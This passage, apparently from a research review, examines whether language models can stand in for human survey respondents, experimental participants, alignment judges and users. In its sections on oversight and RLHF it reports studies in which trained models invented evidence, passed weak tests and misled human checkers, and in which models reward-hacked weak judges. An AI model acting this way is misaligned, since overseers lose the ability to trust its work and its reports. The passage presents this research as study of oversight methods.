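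The failure to match the variety in human answers matters more, because a designer wants to drop questions that everyone answers alike. The simulated answers had about 60% of the variance of the human answers. Training the model on answers from an earlier survey raised the correlation for variety to 0.44, still less than half the human figure.

Some individual predictions were far off. GPT-4.1 predicted that residents typically walked a few times a week, but they reported a few times a month. With only 22 questions, the correlation for average answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90. A researcher starting a new survey also wouldn't have 258 earlier answers from each person to put in the prompts.

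### Screening ideas for an effect

A researcher with hundreds of ideas for experiments might simulate them all and run only those that show a statistically significant effect. Whether this helps depends on how many of the ideas are true. In Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. According to Hullman and colleagues, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and a model has both rates. The simulation would show significant effects for 81 of the true hypotheses and 747 of the 900 false ones, so about 10% of the hypotheses selected would be true, roughly the same share as before screening.

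| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation finds an effect | 81 | 747 |
| Simulation finds no effect | 19 | 153 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The simulation would pass 828 hypotheses, and 81 of them, or 9.8%, would be true. Picking hypotheses at random would give 10%. The share of true hypotheses would be slightly higher among those the simulation rejected, at 11%.

The two rates are the highest that any model in the study reached, and they may come from different models. Some of the "false" effects may also be real ones that the human studies were too small to detect. But even if the false-positive rate were much lower, at 50%, only 15% of the hypotheses that passed the screen would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 9%, with the model still catching 81 of the 100 true hypotheses.

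A screen helps only if the model finds effects more often for true hypotheses than for false ones. A model that finds effects for nearly every hypothesis will screen out almost none. The screen would also discard more true hypotheses on some subjects than on others. In the same study, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

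### Ranking interventions

Choosing among interventions is a more promising use. A health agency with ten versions of a reminder letter only needs to know which ones to test, and a model that exaggerates every effect can still rank them correctly.

Suppose the ten letters have real effects that average 0.10 standard deviations and typically differ from that average by 0.05. A letter chosen at random would have an expected effect of 0.10, and the best of the ten would have one of about 0.18. If the simulated effects have only a moderate correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, the letter with the largest simulated effect would have an expected real effect of about 0.14, which is half of the possible gain over a random choice. These figures assume that the effects follow a bell curve.

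The agency could then test the top three letters on people, including a group that gets no letter, because one letter will rank first even if none of them works. The method is also least reliable for comparing many similar treatments, which is when agencies are most likely to want it. GPT-4 predicted effects less well in megastudies, which make such comparisons, than across separate experiments. Hullman and colleagues expect the ranking to be less precise than it looks.

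Some researchers also suggest using simulations to choose which old findings to retest. Researchers can repeat very few published experiments, so they could simulate many and repeat, with human participants, the ones whose results seem fragile. Famous findings would tend to seem robust in such a test whether or not they are, because the model's training data describes them.

### What survey bodies require

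AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, now restricts how researchers may describe simulated answers. Only human beings count as participants or respondents. Researchers must label any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion, and may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". A report that combines human and AI-generated responses must make clear that some did not come from humans, give the number of human responses, and explain how the researchers generated the rest.

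Under these rules, the Public Sentiment Institute would report 373 human responses and identify the other 114 as AI-generated. AAPOR expects everyone in the field to follow the code, but only its members have agreed to it, and firms that sell simulated respondents don't have to join.

The code also requires researchers to disclose which tasks AI performed and whether people checked its work. For studies that others may want to reproduce, Rothschild and colleagues recommend also disclosing the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts, settings such as temperature, any extra training, and the model's known biases. They urge journals to require these details for publication. Researchers who use a company's product may not be able to find out some of them, and should say so if they can't.

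Their sample wording for a wholly simulated study includes a statement that the study can't have a margin of error. The usual formula would give 1.4 points for 5,000 simulated answers, but that figure reflects only the randomness of the model's draws, not the model's bias. A corrected estimate can have a valid confidence interval because it also uses a human sample.

The task force also advises against reporting the number of simulated answers, since a researcher can generate as many as she likes. That makes sense for a wholly simulated study, but readers need the number to check a corrected estimate. Studies that use corrected estimates should also report the human-only result, the value of λ, and the correlation between predicted and real answers, so readers can see how far the model moved the result and how much precision it added.

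Pew Research Center does not use simulated answers in its polls, but it uses AI for other tasks, such as sorting written answers into categories. Deane says the center's reports will describe any meaningful use of this kind in their methodology sections.

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that runs large surveys, argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs good human data. In *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research*, it calls for established frameworks, human oversight and uses of AI that suit the purpose. NORC hasn't ruled out combining human and synthetic data. The Joint Statistical Meetings program (JSM, 2026) lists an August talk co-written by NORC's Leah Christian on integrating synthetic respondents with panels of people recruited at random.

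## What is lost when no person takes part?

AAPOR's rule that only human beings count as participants would apply even to a model that predicted every answer correctly. Most objections to simulated participants so far have been about errors. Better models may make fewer errors, but some critics think something would still be missing if no person took part.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, three of them commercial products. Fourteen promised faster or larger studies, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues divide the objections into practical and intrinsic ones. Progress may remove the practical obstacles, such as invented facts and poorly represented minorities, but not the intrinsic ones. Some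 objections that look intrinsic actually depend on how accurate the simulations are.

### Right averages for the wrong reasons

Suppose a company enrolls new employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, and 80 of the first 100 stay in. Sixty never open the letter about the plan. The other 40 read it, and half of them opt out. When a model simulates the same 100 employees, 80 also stay in. But the letter is in the prompt, so no simulated employee can leave it unopened. The model may instead have reached 80 by treating the preselected option as the employer's advice.

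The forecast is perfect until the company changes the form. If everyone now has to tick yes or no, and the people who ignored the letter choose in the same proportions as those who read it, enrollment falls to 50. The model may still predict 80 if the new form recommends the plan, as the old one did. A reliable link between people's circumstances and what they do is enough to predict behavior, but explaining it requires knowing what causes it, and so what would change it.

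This may have happened with Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one. Researchers who build simulations distinguish generative sufficiency (simulated agents can produce the outcome) from mechanistic plausibility (they produce it in a way that real people might). *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) lists confusion between the two as one of the field's methodological problems.

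Asking the simulated employees for their reasons wouldn't help. The model would probably reply, "I never got around to opening the letter," because employees write such things, but that reason would be true of the employees and not of the model. Some researchers nevertheless offer a model's explanations as evidence that a simulation is trustworthy. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, calls this practice "a big fraught pile of worms". People misreport their reasons too, so psychologists change the conditions and watch what happens. They can learn more about a model this way than from its explanations.

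Törnberg and colleagues simulated social media platforms to see which designs made posts more toxic, and wrote that the agents were responding to posts "that trigger or upset them". Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) object in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that a language model has no emotions, so being upset can't be the cause of the toxicity.

Agnew and colleagues think the difficulty is deeper. A researcher who sees someone rate a website 2 out of 7 knows what the 2 means partly because she could have been the participant herself. They call this the possibility of "trading places". If an alien appeared in the laboratory and knocked the mouse so that the computer recorded a 2, the researcher would have a rating but no reason to think that the alien preferred anything. A language model learns from human writing, so it isn't wholly alien, but Agnew and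 colleagues doubt that anyone can trade places with it.

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify relying on an opaque simulation. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) describes those who think it is as reliabilists. Others also want an account of the process, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results.

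The pension example suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a model correctly predicted enrollment under the original form, the yes-or-no form and every other version, a researcher could find the reason for people's behavior by experimenting on the simulation, since enrollment would fall whenever the form forced people to choose. Better data could therefore answer much of this objection, but they would have to cover many changes in circumstances, because a match on one average isn't enough.

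### Mice, equations and simulated neighbors

Scientists already learn from models that are very different from people. Drugs that work in mice often fail in humans, but mice are still useful because researchers know a good deal about how the two species differ, and human trials follow. Rossi and colleagues, citing the statistician George Box, similarly argue that a wrong mathematical model is useful when its users know how and why it is wrong. They argue that it is hard to find out how and why a language model is wrong.

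Simple models can also explain things that realistic ones can't. The Bass model describes how a new product spreads. In each period, a person who doesn't own the product buys it with probability

p + qF,

where F is the share of people who already own it, p is the pull of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, the probability is 7% when a tenth of people own the product and 23% when half do. If the researcher sets q to zero, it stays at 3%. The difference is the contribution of imitation.

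*Too Human to Model* (2025) describes a version of the Bass model of product adoption with language-model agents. Simulated neighbors can chat about a product, but no single number represents imitation. A researcher can rerun the simulation without the conversations, though this removes everything else the neighbors discussed along with the imitation. The paper concludes that such agents can fall into an "uncanny valley", too detailed to make a mechanism clear but not realistic enough to behave like people. It recommends them for role play and for studying how people interact with AI.

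Agnew and colleagues add that researchers rarely mistake an equation for a person, but fluent text makes that mistake easy.

### When the answer is a surprise

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely tracked average human ones. Four philosophers, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They point out that the uses Dillion's team recommended don't replace anyone, because thinking up hypotheses never required participants and checking human data against a model requires the human data. The philosophers also argue that a model reads too well to reveal which questions people would struggle with. Hazra and colleagues have since shown that simulated respondents can find ambiguous wording, although a clear question can still be too long for a tired reader.

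Their main argument concerns a new moral scenario for which no human data exist. If the model's answer is surprising, the researcher can't tell whether people would judge the same way or whether the model has reacted to an irrelevant detail of the prompt, so she has to ask people.

Some invented numbers show how far this argument reaches. Suppose a model is right about the majority view 80% of the time, and a researcher is 95% sure that most people would condemn a certain act. If the model agrees, she can be almost 99% sure. If it predicts approval, the chance that most people approve is

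(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

The surprising answer is more interesting, but it is still probably wrong. If the model were right 99% of the time, the surprising answer would have an 84% chance of being right. The objection therefore weakens as models improve, provided they are just as accurate in unusual scenarios, where Harding and colleagues expect them to fail.

They accept that a model can justify a small change of opinion. If GPT-4 rates controlled forest burns as morally good, that offers a little reassurance that some people would too. But many sources can offer that much without counting as experimental data.

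### No fixed date and no body

Harding and colleagues' last argument is that moral opinion keeps changing, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to gay and transgender people did in the 2000s, while a model's training reflects a past period. Agnew and colleagues call this "value lock-in", and say that a model trained on text from before 2018 would not predict how social media users' concern about privacy changed after March of that year.

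*Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) lists the same problem, which it calls atemporality, among six features of current models that are likely to make simulations unrealistic. The other five are bias, uniformity, disembodiment, "alien intelligence" and the way models handle the cultures of different languages. Kozlowski and Evans discuss promising remedies for all six, and both also co-wrote *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, which calls the main challenges tractable. They still regard checks against human data as essential.

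Newer training text or a summary of recent news would bring a model more up to date, but the new opinions have to come from people. If simulated polls replaced real ones, later models would learn public opinion partly from earlier models' predictions.

A language model's lack of a body matters most when researchers study nonverbal behavior. Psychologists measure reaction times, facial expressions and pupil size, and Dillion and colleagues concede that studies of littering, gestures, crowds and intimacy need human participants. A model simulating Milgram's obedience experiment can estimate how many shocks a participant would give, but Milgram's participants also sweated and trembled, which showed how much obeying distressed them. For prediction, the problem is largely a shortage of data. Models trained on video and physical measurements might predict some of these responses, since a program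 doesn't need to feel hunger to forecast what hungry people buy.

### Which questions get asked

Crockett and Messeri (2025) argue in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that simulated participants could worsen psychology's dependence on Western samples, even though they seem to offer a solution. The simulations could give researchers the illusion that their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a psychologist might find an effect in 200 American students, then simulate the study in 60 countries and see the effect in every one. If the model has applied the American pattern to all 60, the simulations don't show that the effect exists outside the United States.

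An accurate model would not make that error, but the psychologist would still have studied only what fits in a prompt, such as a short scenario with a scale from 1 to 7. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) call this the illusion of exploratory breadth: scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones their AI tools can test. They also describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, and an illusion of objectivity, in which a tool seems to have no point of view. They argue that better models wouldn't cure these illusions and that more humanlike ones could strengthen them, because researchers would trust those models more.

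These are predictions about how scientists will behave, so evidence could support or undermine them. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, cites Hao and colleagues (2024), who found that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. That finding is about AI tools in general, not simulated participants. Crockett also warns that funding from technology companies favors questions that suit their products, and calls for continued investment in ethnography and other work that can't be reduced to numbers.

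Human samples can also be unrepresentative. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), Grossmann asks how anyone knows that a sample represents human behavior in general, and says these are "questions for any social science study". He is right that a sample of 200 students excludes nearly everyone, but readers can see this in the paper's description of its participants, while a table of 60 simulated countries hides who was excluded.

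*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a direct reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique correct but incomplete. It says they conflate using models to replace participants with using them to make diverse human research easier. It argues that models, when paired with human validation, can lower the cost and access barriers that keep research narrow. This is a fair defense of exploratory use, which claims much less than replacement. But the objection about breadth still partly applies, because a lab that tests on people only the ideas that worked in simulation will never test the others.

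### Having a say

The objections that would remain even if simulations were accurate concern what researchers owe people. Agnew and colleagues distinguish representation, which means finding out people's interests and responding to them, from inclusion, which means giving people some power over the work. Participants can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an abusive study to the authorities or the press, but a model prompted to play them does none of this on their behalf.

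Even if a model could predict every vote, the government couldn't cancel the election, because voting lets citizens remove their leaders and also measures what they want. Similarly, a perfect forecast of what disabled residents think of a bus plan would inform the city without giving those residents a say. Munger makes a more general objection in *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, arguing that the goal of social science "cannot be to eliminate humans".

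Agnew and colleagues' argument is weaker for much ordinary research. Someone who spends four minutes rating garden-path sentences has hardly any influence over the study, and loses little if a model does it instead. The argument is strongest where the results will shape a product or a policy, especially for groups that researchers have exploited or ignored. Agnew and colleagues also leave room for simulation in which a community helps set the aims, monitors its simulated stand-ins and can demand changes.

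Carnegie Mellon University's *Can generative AI replace humans in qualitative research studies* describes a paper that raises concerns about consent and data collection when models stand in for interviewees. Statisticians forecast the behavior of groups from census data without asking each member, so a forecast about a group doesn't obviously need everyone's permission. A digital twin is different because it imitates a particular person. A woman who agreed to an interview about her job can decline a later question about abortion, but her twin will answer it, and a more accurate twin reveals more about her.

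Groups can also refuse to take part. The reply to Crockett and Messeri lists marginalized communities' resistance to conventional recruitment as a barrier that AI tools can lower. Better tools would help people take part if they are hard to recruit because the surveys are badly translated, but simulating people who have decided not to be studied overrides their decision.

### Sparing people harm

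Agnew and colleagues accept that one motive for simulation remains despite the practical obstacles, because a researcher might think that protecting participants is worth some loss of accuracy. One proposal they reviewed, by Aher and colleagues, gives the example of testing what to say to a person who is suicidal, since trying out bad advice on real people would be unethical.

If the simulation were known to be accurate, sparing participants from risk would be a strong reason to use it. Otherwise, it may only postpone the risk. A crisis line that adopts wording tested only on simulated callers will be experimenting on its first real callers, who haven't agreed to take part. The staff could instead use the simulation to discard wording that looks harmful and then, with their consent, have experienced counselors and people who have survived a suicidal crisis review the rest before any caller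 hears it.

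## Can a model replace the human judge in alignment experiments?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, measures human judgment in two settings. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then tune the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

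The other setting is scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

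Many oversight experiments use debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who couldn't settle the question alone picks an answer. For example, an engineer might have to approve an AI-written bridge design that is too complicated for her to check. One system defends the design, and the other points out that a certain beam is too thin. She then has to check only the beam. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

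The judge in these experiments has to know less than the systems being judged. Researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge, which is cheaper and faster than using a person. They also hope that a weak model judging a strong one resembles a person judging a future AI system. The resemblance is loose, because a weak model may know thousands of facts that a person doesn't, yet lose track of a long argument that a person could follow.

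### Debates before people and models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had humans and language models judge debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Each debate was over a question about a science fiction story, with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked the genuine quotes. The researchers trained and selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30.

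| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over the question alone for both model and human judges. But its advantage over consultancy was 22 points for models and only 10 for people, who were much more accurate than models when they heard from a single consultant. A lab that tested only model judges would have correctly chosen debate over consultancy, but it would have expected more than twice the advantage that people got.

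Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only model judges, which let them cover nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it was hardly better when the judge and the debaters had the same information.

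That last result could mean that debate is a weak method or that the models were poor judges of debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected that post-training had prepared the models to answer questions directly but not to weigh arguments. They named the lack of human judges as a limitation. An experiment with people could have helped tell the two explanations apart.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half skeptical, judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Model judges without personas scored 69.8% after debates, almost the same as the human judges. Models with personas based on people's demographics and beliefs scored 78.5%.

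Rahman and colleagues see the higher score as a sign that such models could supervise advanced AI. But the personas, which should have made the models more like the human judges, made their accuracy less like that of people. A supervisor should be as accurate as possible, while a stand-in for a person should be right as often as that person and wrong about the same things.

The largest recent comparison shows how far apart those two aims can be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people for five experiments, choosing roughly equal numbers with true and false general beliefs about each topic. About a fifth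 of them judged a debate alone and then answered the question it covered. The table compares these people with models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the other two could be due to chance. People improved the most but were still only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, so most of these models would make better supervisors on these questions. They are poor stand-ins for the public, though, because they answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, which left little room for improvement.

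Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by telling the models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Average accuracy before the debates fell to about 50%, as intended, but Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one. After the debates, Claude's accuracy with a false belief fell to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Whether a "misinformed" judge changed its answer thus depended on the model. Claude may have treated the false belief as an instruction to follow rather than an opinion to reconsider.

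### Simulated raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to simulate the people who compare answers in RLHF, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. Its simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a human rater.

Agreement with human raters wasn't enough to make the simulation realistic. A reward model copies its raters' preferences imperfectly, and an assistant trained against it for too long starts to exploit the imperfections. Its scores keep rising while people like its answers less, a problem known as over-optimization. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater, the simulation didn't reproduce this problem, because GPT-4 was much more consistent than people, and a researcher relying on it would have concluded that longer training was safe.

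They therefore used 13 simulated raters, made from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the choices at random during training. With this added noise, over-optimization appeared as it did with human raters. The simulation also ranked 11 systems almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for only the systems the team had trained).

But the noisy simulated ratings were worse than GPT-4's consistent ones for training an assistant that people would like. People preferred the answers of a model trained on their own ratings to those of a reference model 55% of the time. They preferred the answers of a model trained on GPT-4's consistent ratings 50% of the time, and those of one trained on the noisy simulated ratings 43% of the time, compared with 44% before any of this training.

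Random reversals also imitate only inconsistent human errors. They can't reproduce a consistent bias, such as a rater's preference for long answers because they look thorough. In AlpacaFarm both the people and the models preferred longer answers, so the simulation already had that bias, but it would have missed any bias that only people had.

Newer models often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as raters, and 27 reached this level. Its human raters agreed closely with one another (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests the answers were fairly easy to grade.

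A model's agreement with human judges is harder to interpret when the judges disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the people. Each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human rating. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own. But the human average was very noisy. By a rough calculation, even a perfect rater would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three people who agree that little.

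As with simulated treatment effects, a model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's and still be too high or too low. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test on business decisions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings correlated strongly with people's, but it overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with one another, but strong models gave lower scores than the raters did.

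### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Oversight experiments are meant to find the errors a judge misses. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a model judge may get the same questions wrong as the system it judges. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge works out its own answer to each question and approves the system's answer if the two match. The table compares three invented judges.

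| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers approved (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with unrelated errors | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| Model with shared errors | 90% | 60 | 40 |
| Person with unrelated errors | 80% | 20 | 180 |

Both models are 90% accurate, but one approves six times as many wrong answers. The person is less accurate than either model but catches 80 of the system's errors, twice as many as the model that shares those errors. Reporting only accuracy would give a misleading ranking of the judges.

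Researchers can measure the overlap by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. If both are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The error consistency is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The model with shared errors agrees with the system on 92% of questions, so k = (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56. A value of 0 would mean the errors overlap only by chance.

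Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to include the probabilities that models give to each option. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

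Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but newer work points the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers that a specialized judging model had confidently misjudged. The median verdict of three language models matched the wrong verdict on 82 of them. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Shared errors would produce that pattern, but so would a general tendency to approve.

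Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time, but three models that make the same mistakes stay at 60%. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65%. Voting produced no significant gain for panels of models. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

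### Errors that people accept

People's errors may also be related to the system's. Training a system on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice, but the ones they miss can survive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to check the results. Checkers had three minutes per story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes per program.

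During training, simulated approval replaced human approval. A program was approved if it passed the two simplest of the available tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This seemed a good simulation of a human rater, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person's and another's.

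Training raised human approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved their correctness, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. Some programs passed the simple tests but failed harder ones. On questions about stories, where the reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented evidence or cited only the parts of the story that supported their answers.

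The models had learned to raise the simulated rater's scores, so those scores could not have revealed the problem. An answer key could show that the models weren't improving, but only human checkers could show that people were now easier to fool.

In an ICLR blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the training setup of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The training code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

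Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that developers often have to shorten long texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The critique is strong evidence against treating the result as typical of RLHF. It weakens the finding about people much less, because they had the full time limit and the story and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

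Style can also mislead human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that techniques such as jargon and padding moved 369 people's verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whichever side was right.

### What a human check has to cover

The case for model judges is that researchers can't afford to test every idea on people. Khan and colleagues' human study took more than a thousand hours of paid work, and Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions but more than 75,000 from models. Some experiments would be almost impossible with human judges because training requires a verdict on every attempt, far more than people could supply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model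 quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but the judge stayed accurate when a critic argued against the model.

Such experiments also provide direct evidence about AI judges, which many developers already use in training. If a model will do the judging in practice, the experiment doesn't need to simulate a person. Using a model judge is harder to justify when researchers draw conclusions about human oversight from the results.

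For that purpose, a human check should measure the gap between methods as well as accuracy under the best one. It should also include some methods that did badly with model judges. A lab that screened methods with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge might have dropped debate when accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, and so not learned that it helped people.

The check should report approvals of wrong answers separately from rejections of right ones, since they have different consequences and shared errors affect them differently. Its judges should have the knowledge and time that real supervisors would have. The trained and selected judges in Khan and colleagues' study are a better guide to professional raters than members of the public are, but professional raters might still know less about the subject than the AI system does.

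By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference between 60% and 70% accuracy takes about 360 independent human verdicts on each method, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,500. That is practical for comparing two or three final candidates. Researchers can also use the human verdicts to correct estimates based on a larger set of model verdicts, as with surveys. But the correction applies only to the system that people judged. If developers then train it further against the model judge, it may learn new ways to get favorable verdicts from that judge, and people will have to judge its answers again.

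## Can simulated users show how an AI system affects people?

Unlike a model judge, which reads a finished answer or debate, a simulated user takes part in the conversation, so its messages affect what the AI system does next. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its companion chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. A researcher writes a prompt describing a user, such as a recently divorced man who has stopped returning his friends' calls. A model then plays the man in a conversation with the chatbot for perhaps 20 turns, and a judge model marks every reply that flatters him or discourages him from seeing friends. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of invented users with both the old and new versions of the chatbot.

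If a new version of a chatbot discourages friendship in 12% of its conversations with a simulated man, and the old version does so in 3% (invented numbers), the researcher has learned how the chatbot's behavior changed. She hasn't learned whether real men like him see their friends less, because the simulated man has no friends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 report on experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behavior change. Simulated users can help to measure propensity, but they can only predict efficacy.

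### One evaluation, claim by claim

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often four chatbots behaved like people, for example by expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. They wrote 120 opening messages and adapted each to eight scenarios, such as planning a trip, which gave 960 conversations per chatbot. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns. Three judge models then labeled the replies for 13 kinds of humanlike behavior, and a word count measured a fourteenth, first-person pronouns such as "I".

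The researchers then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version's prompt encouraged humanlike behavior and the other's discouraged it. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25.

| Claim | Evidence in the study | Does it need human participants? |
|---|---|---|
| All four chatbots often validate what users say | Simulated conversations | No, if the simulated users write as people do |
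| Many humanlike behaviors first appear after the opening reply | Simulated conversations | No, on the same condition |
| People see a chatbot that behaves this way as more humanlike | 1,101 people | Yes |
| People come to rely on it too much or grow attached to it | None (the paper cites other research) | Yes, probably over weeks |

The human experiment is good evidence for the third claim, but it compared two versions designed to be very different. The four ordinary chatbots behaved similarly, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the differences between them.

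The condition in the first two rows is also hard to check. Crowdworkers rated the simulated user's messages as more humanlike than the chatbots' (4.46 compared with 3.47), but a message can sound human without being what a person would have written in that situation. The main kinds of behavior stayed in the same order of frequency when a different model played the user, which is somewhat reassuring.

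### Customers who are too easy to help

Simulated messages should resemble real ones because a system's behavior depends on what users write. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20% of its replies to long, emotional messages and 5% of its replies to short ones. If 90% of simulated messages are long, the measured rate of flattery is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%. If only 30% of real messages are long, the true rate is 9.5%.

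The best evidence on how simulated and real users differ comes from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests for an airline and a shop. A model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The table shows how messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, differed from people's.

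| Share of messages that… | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
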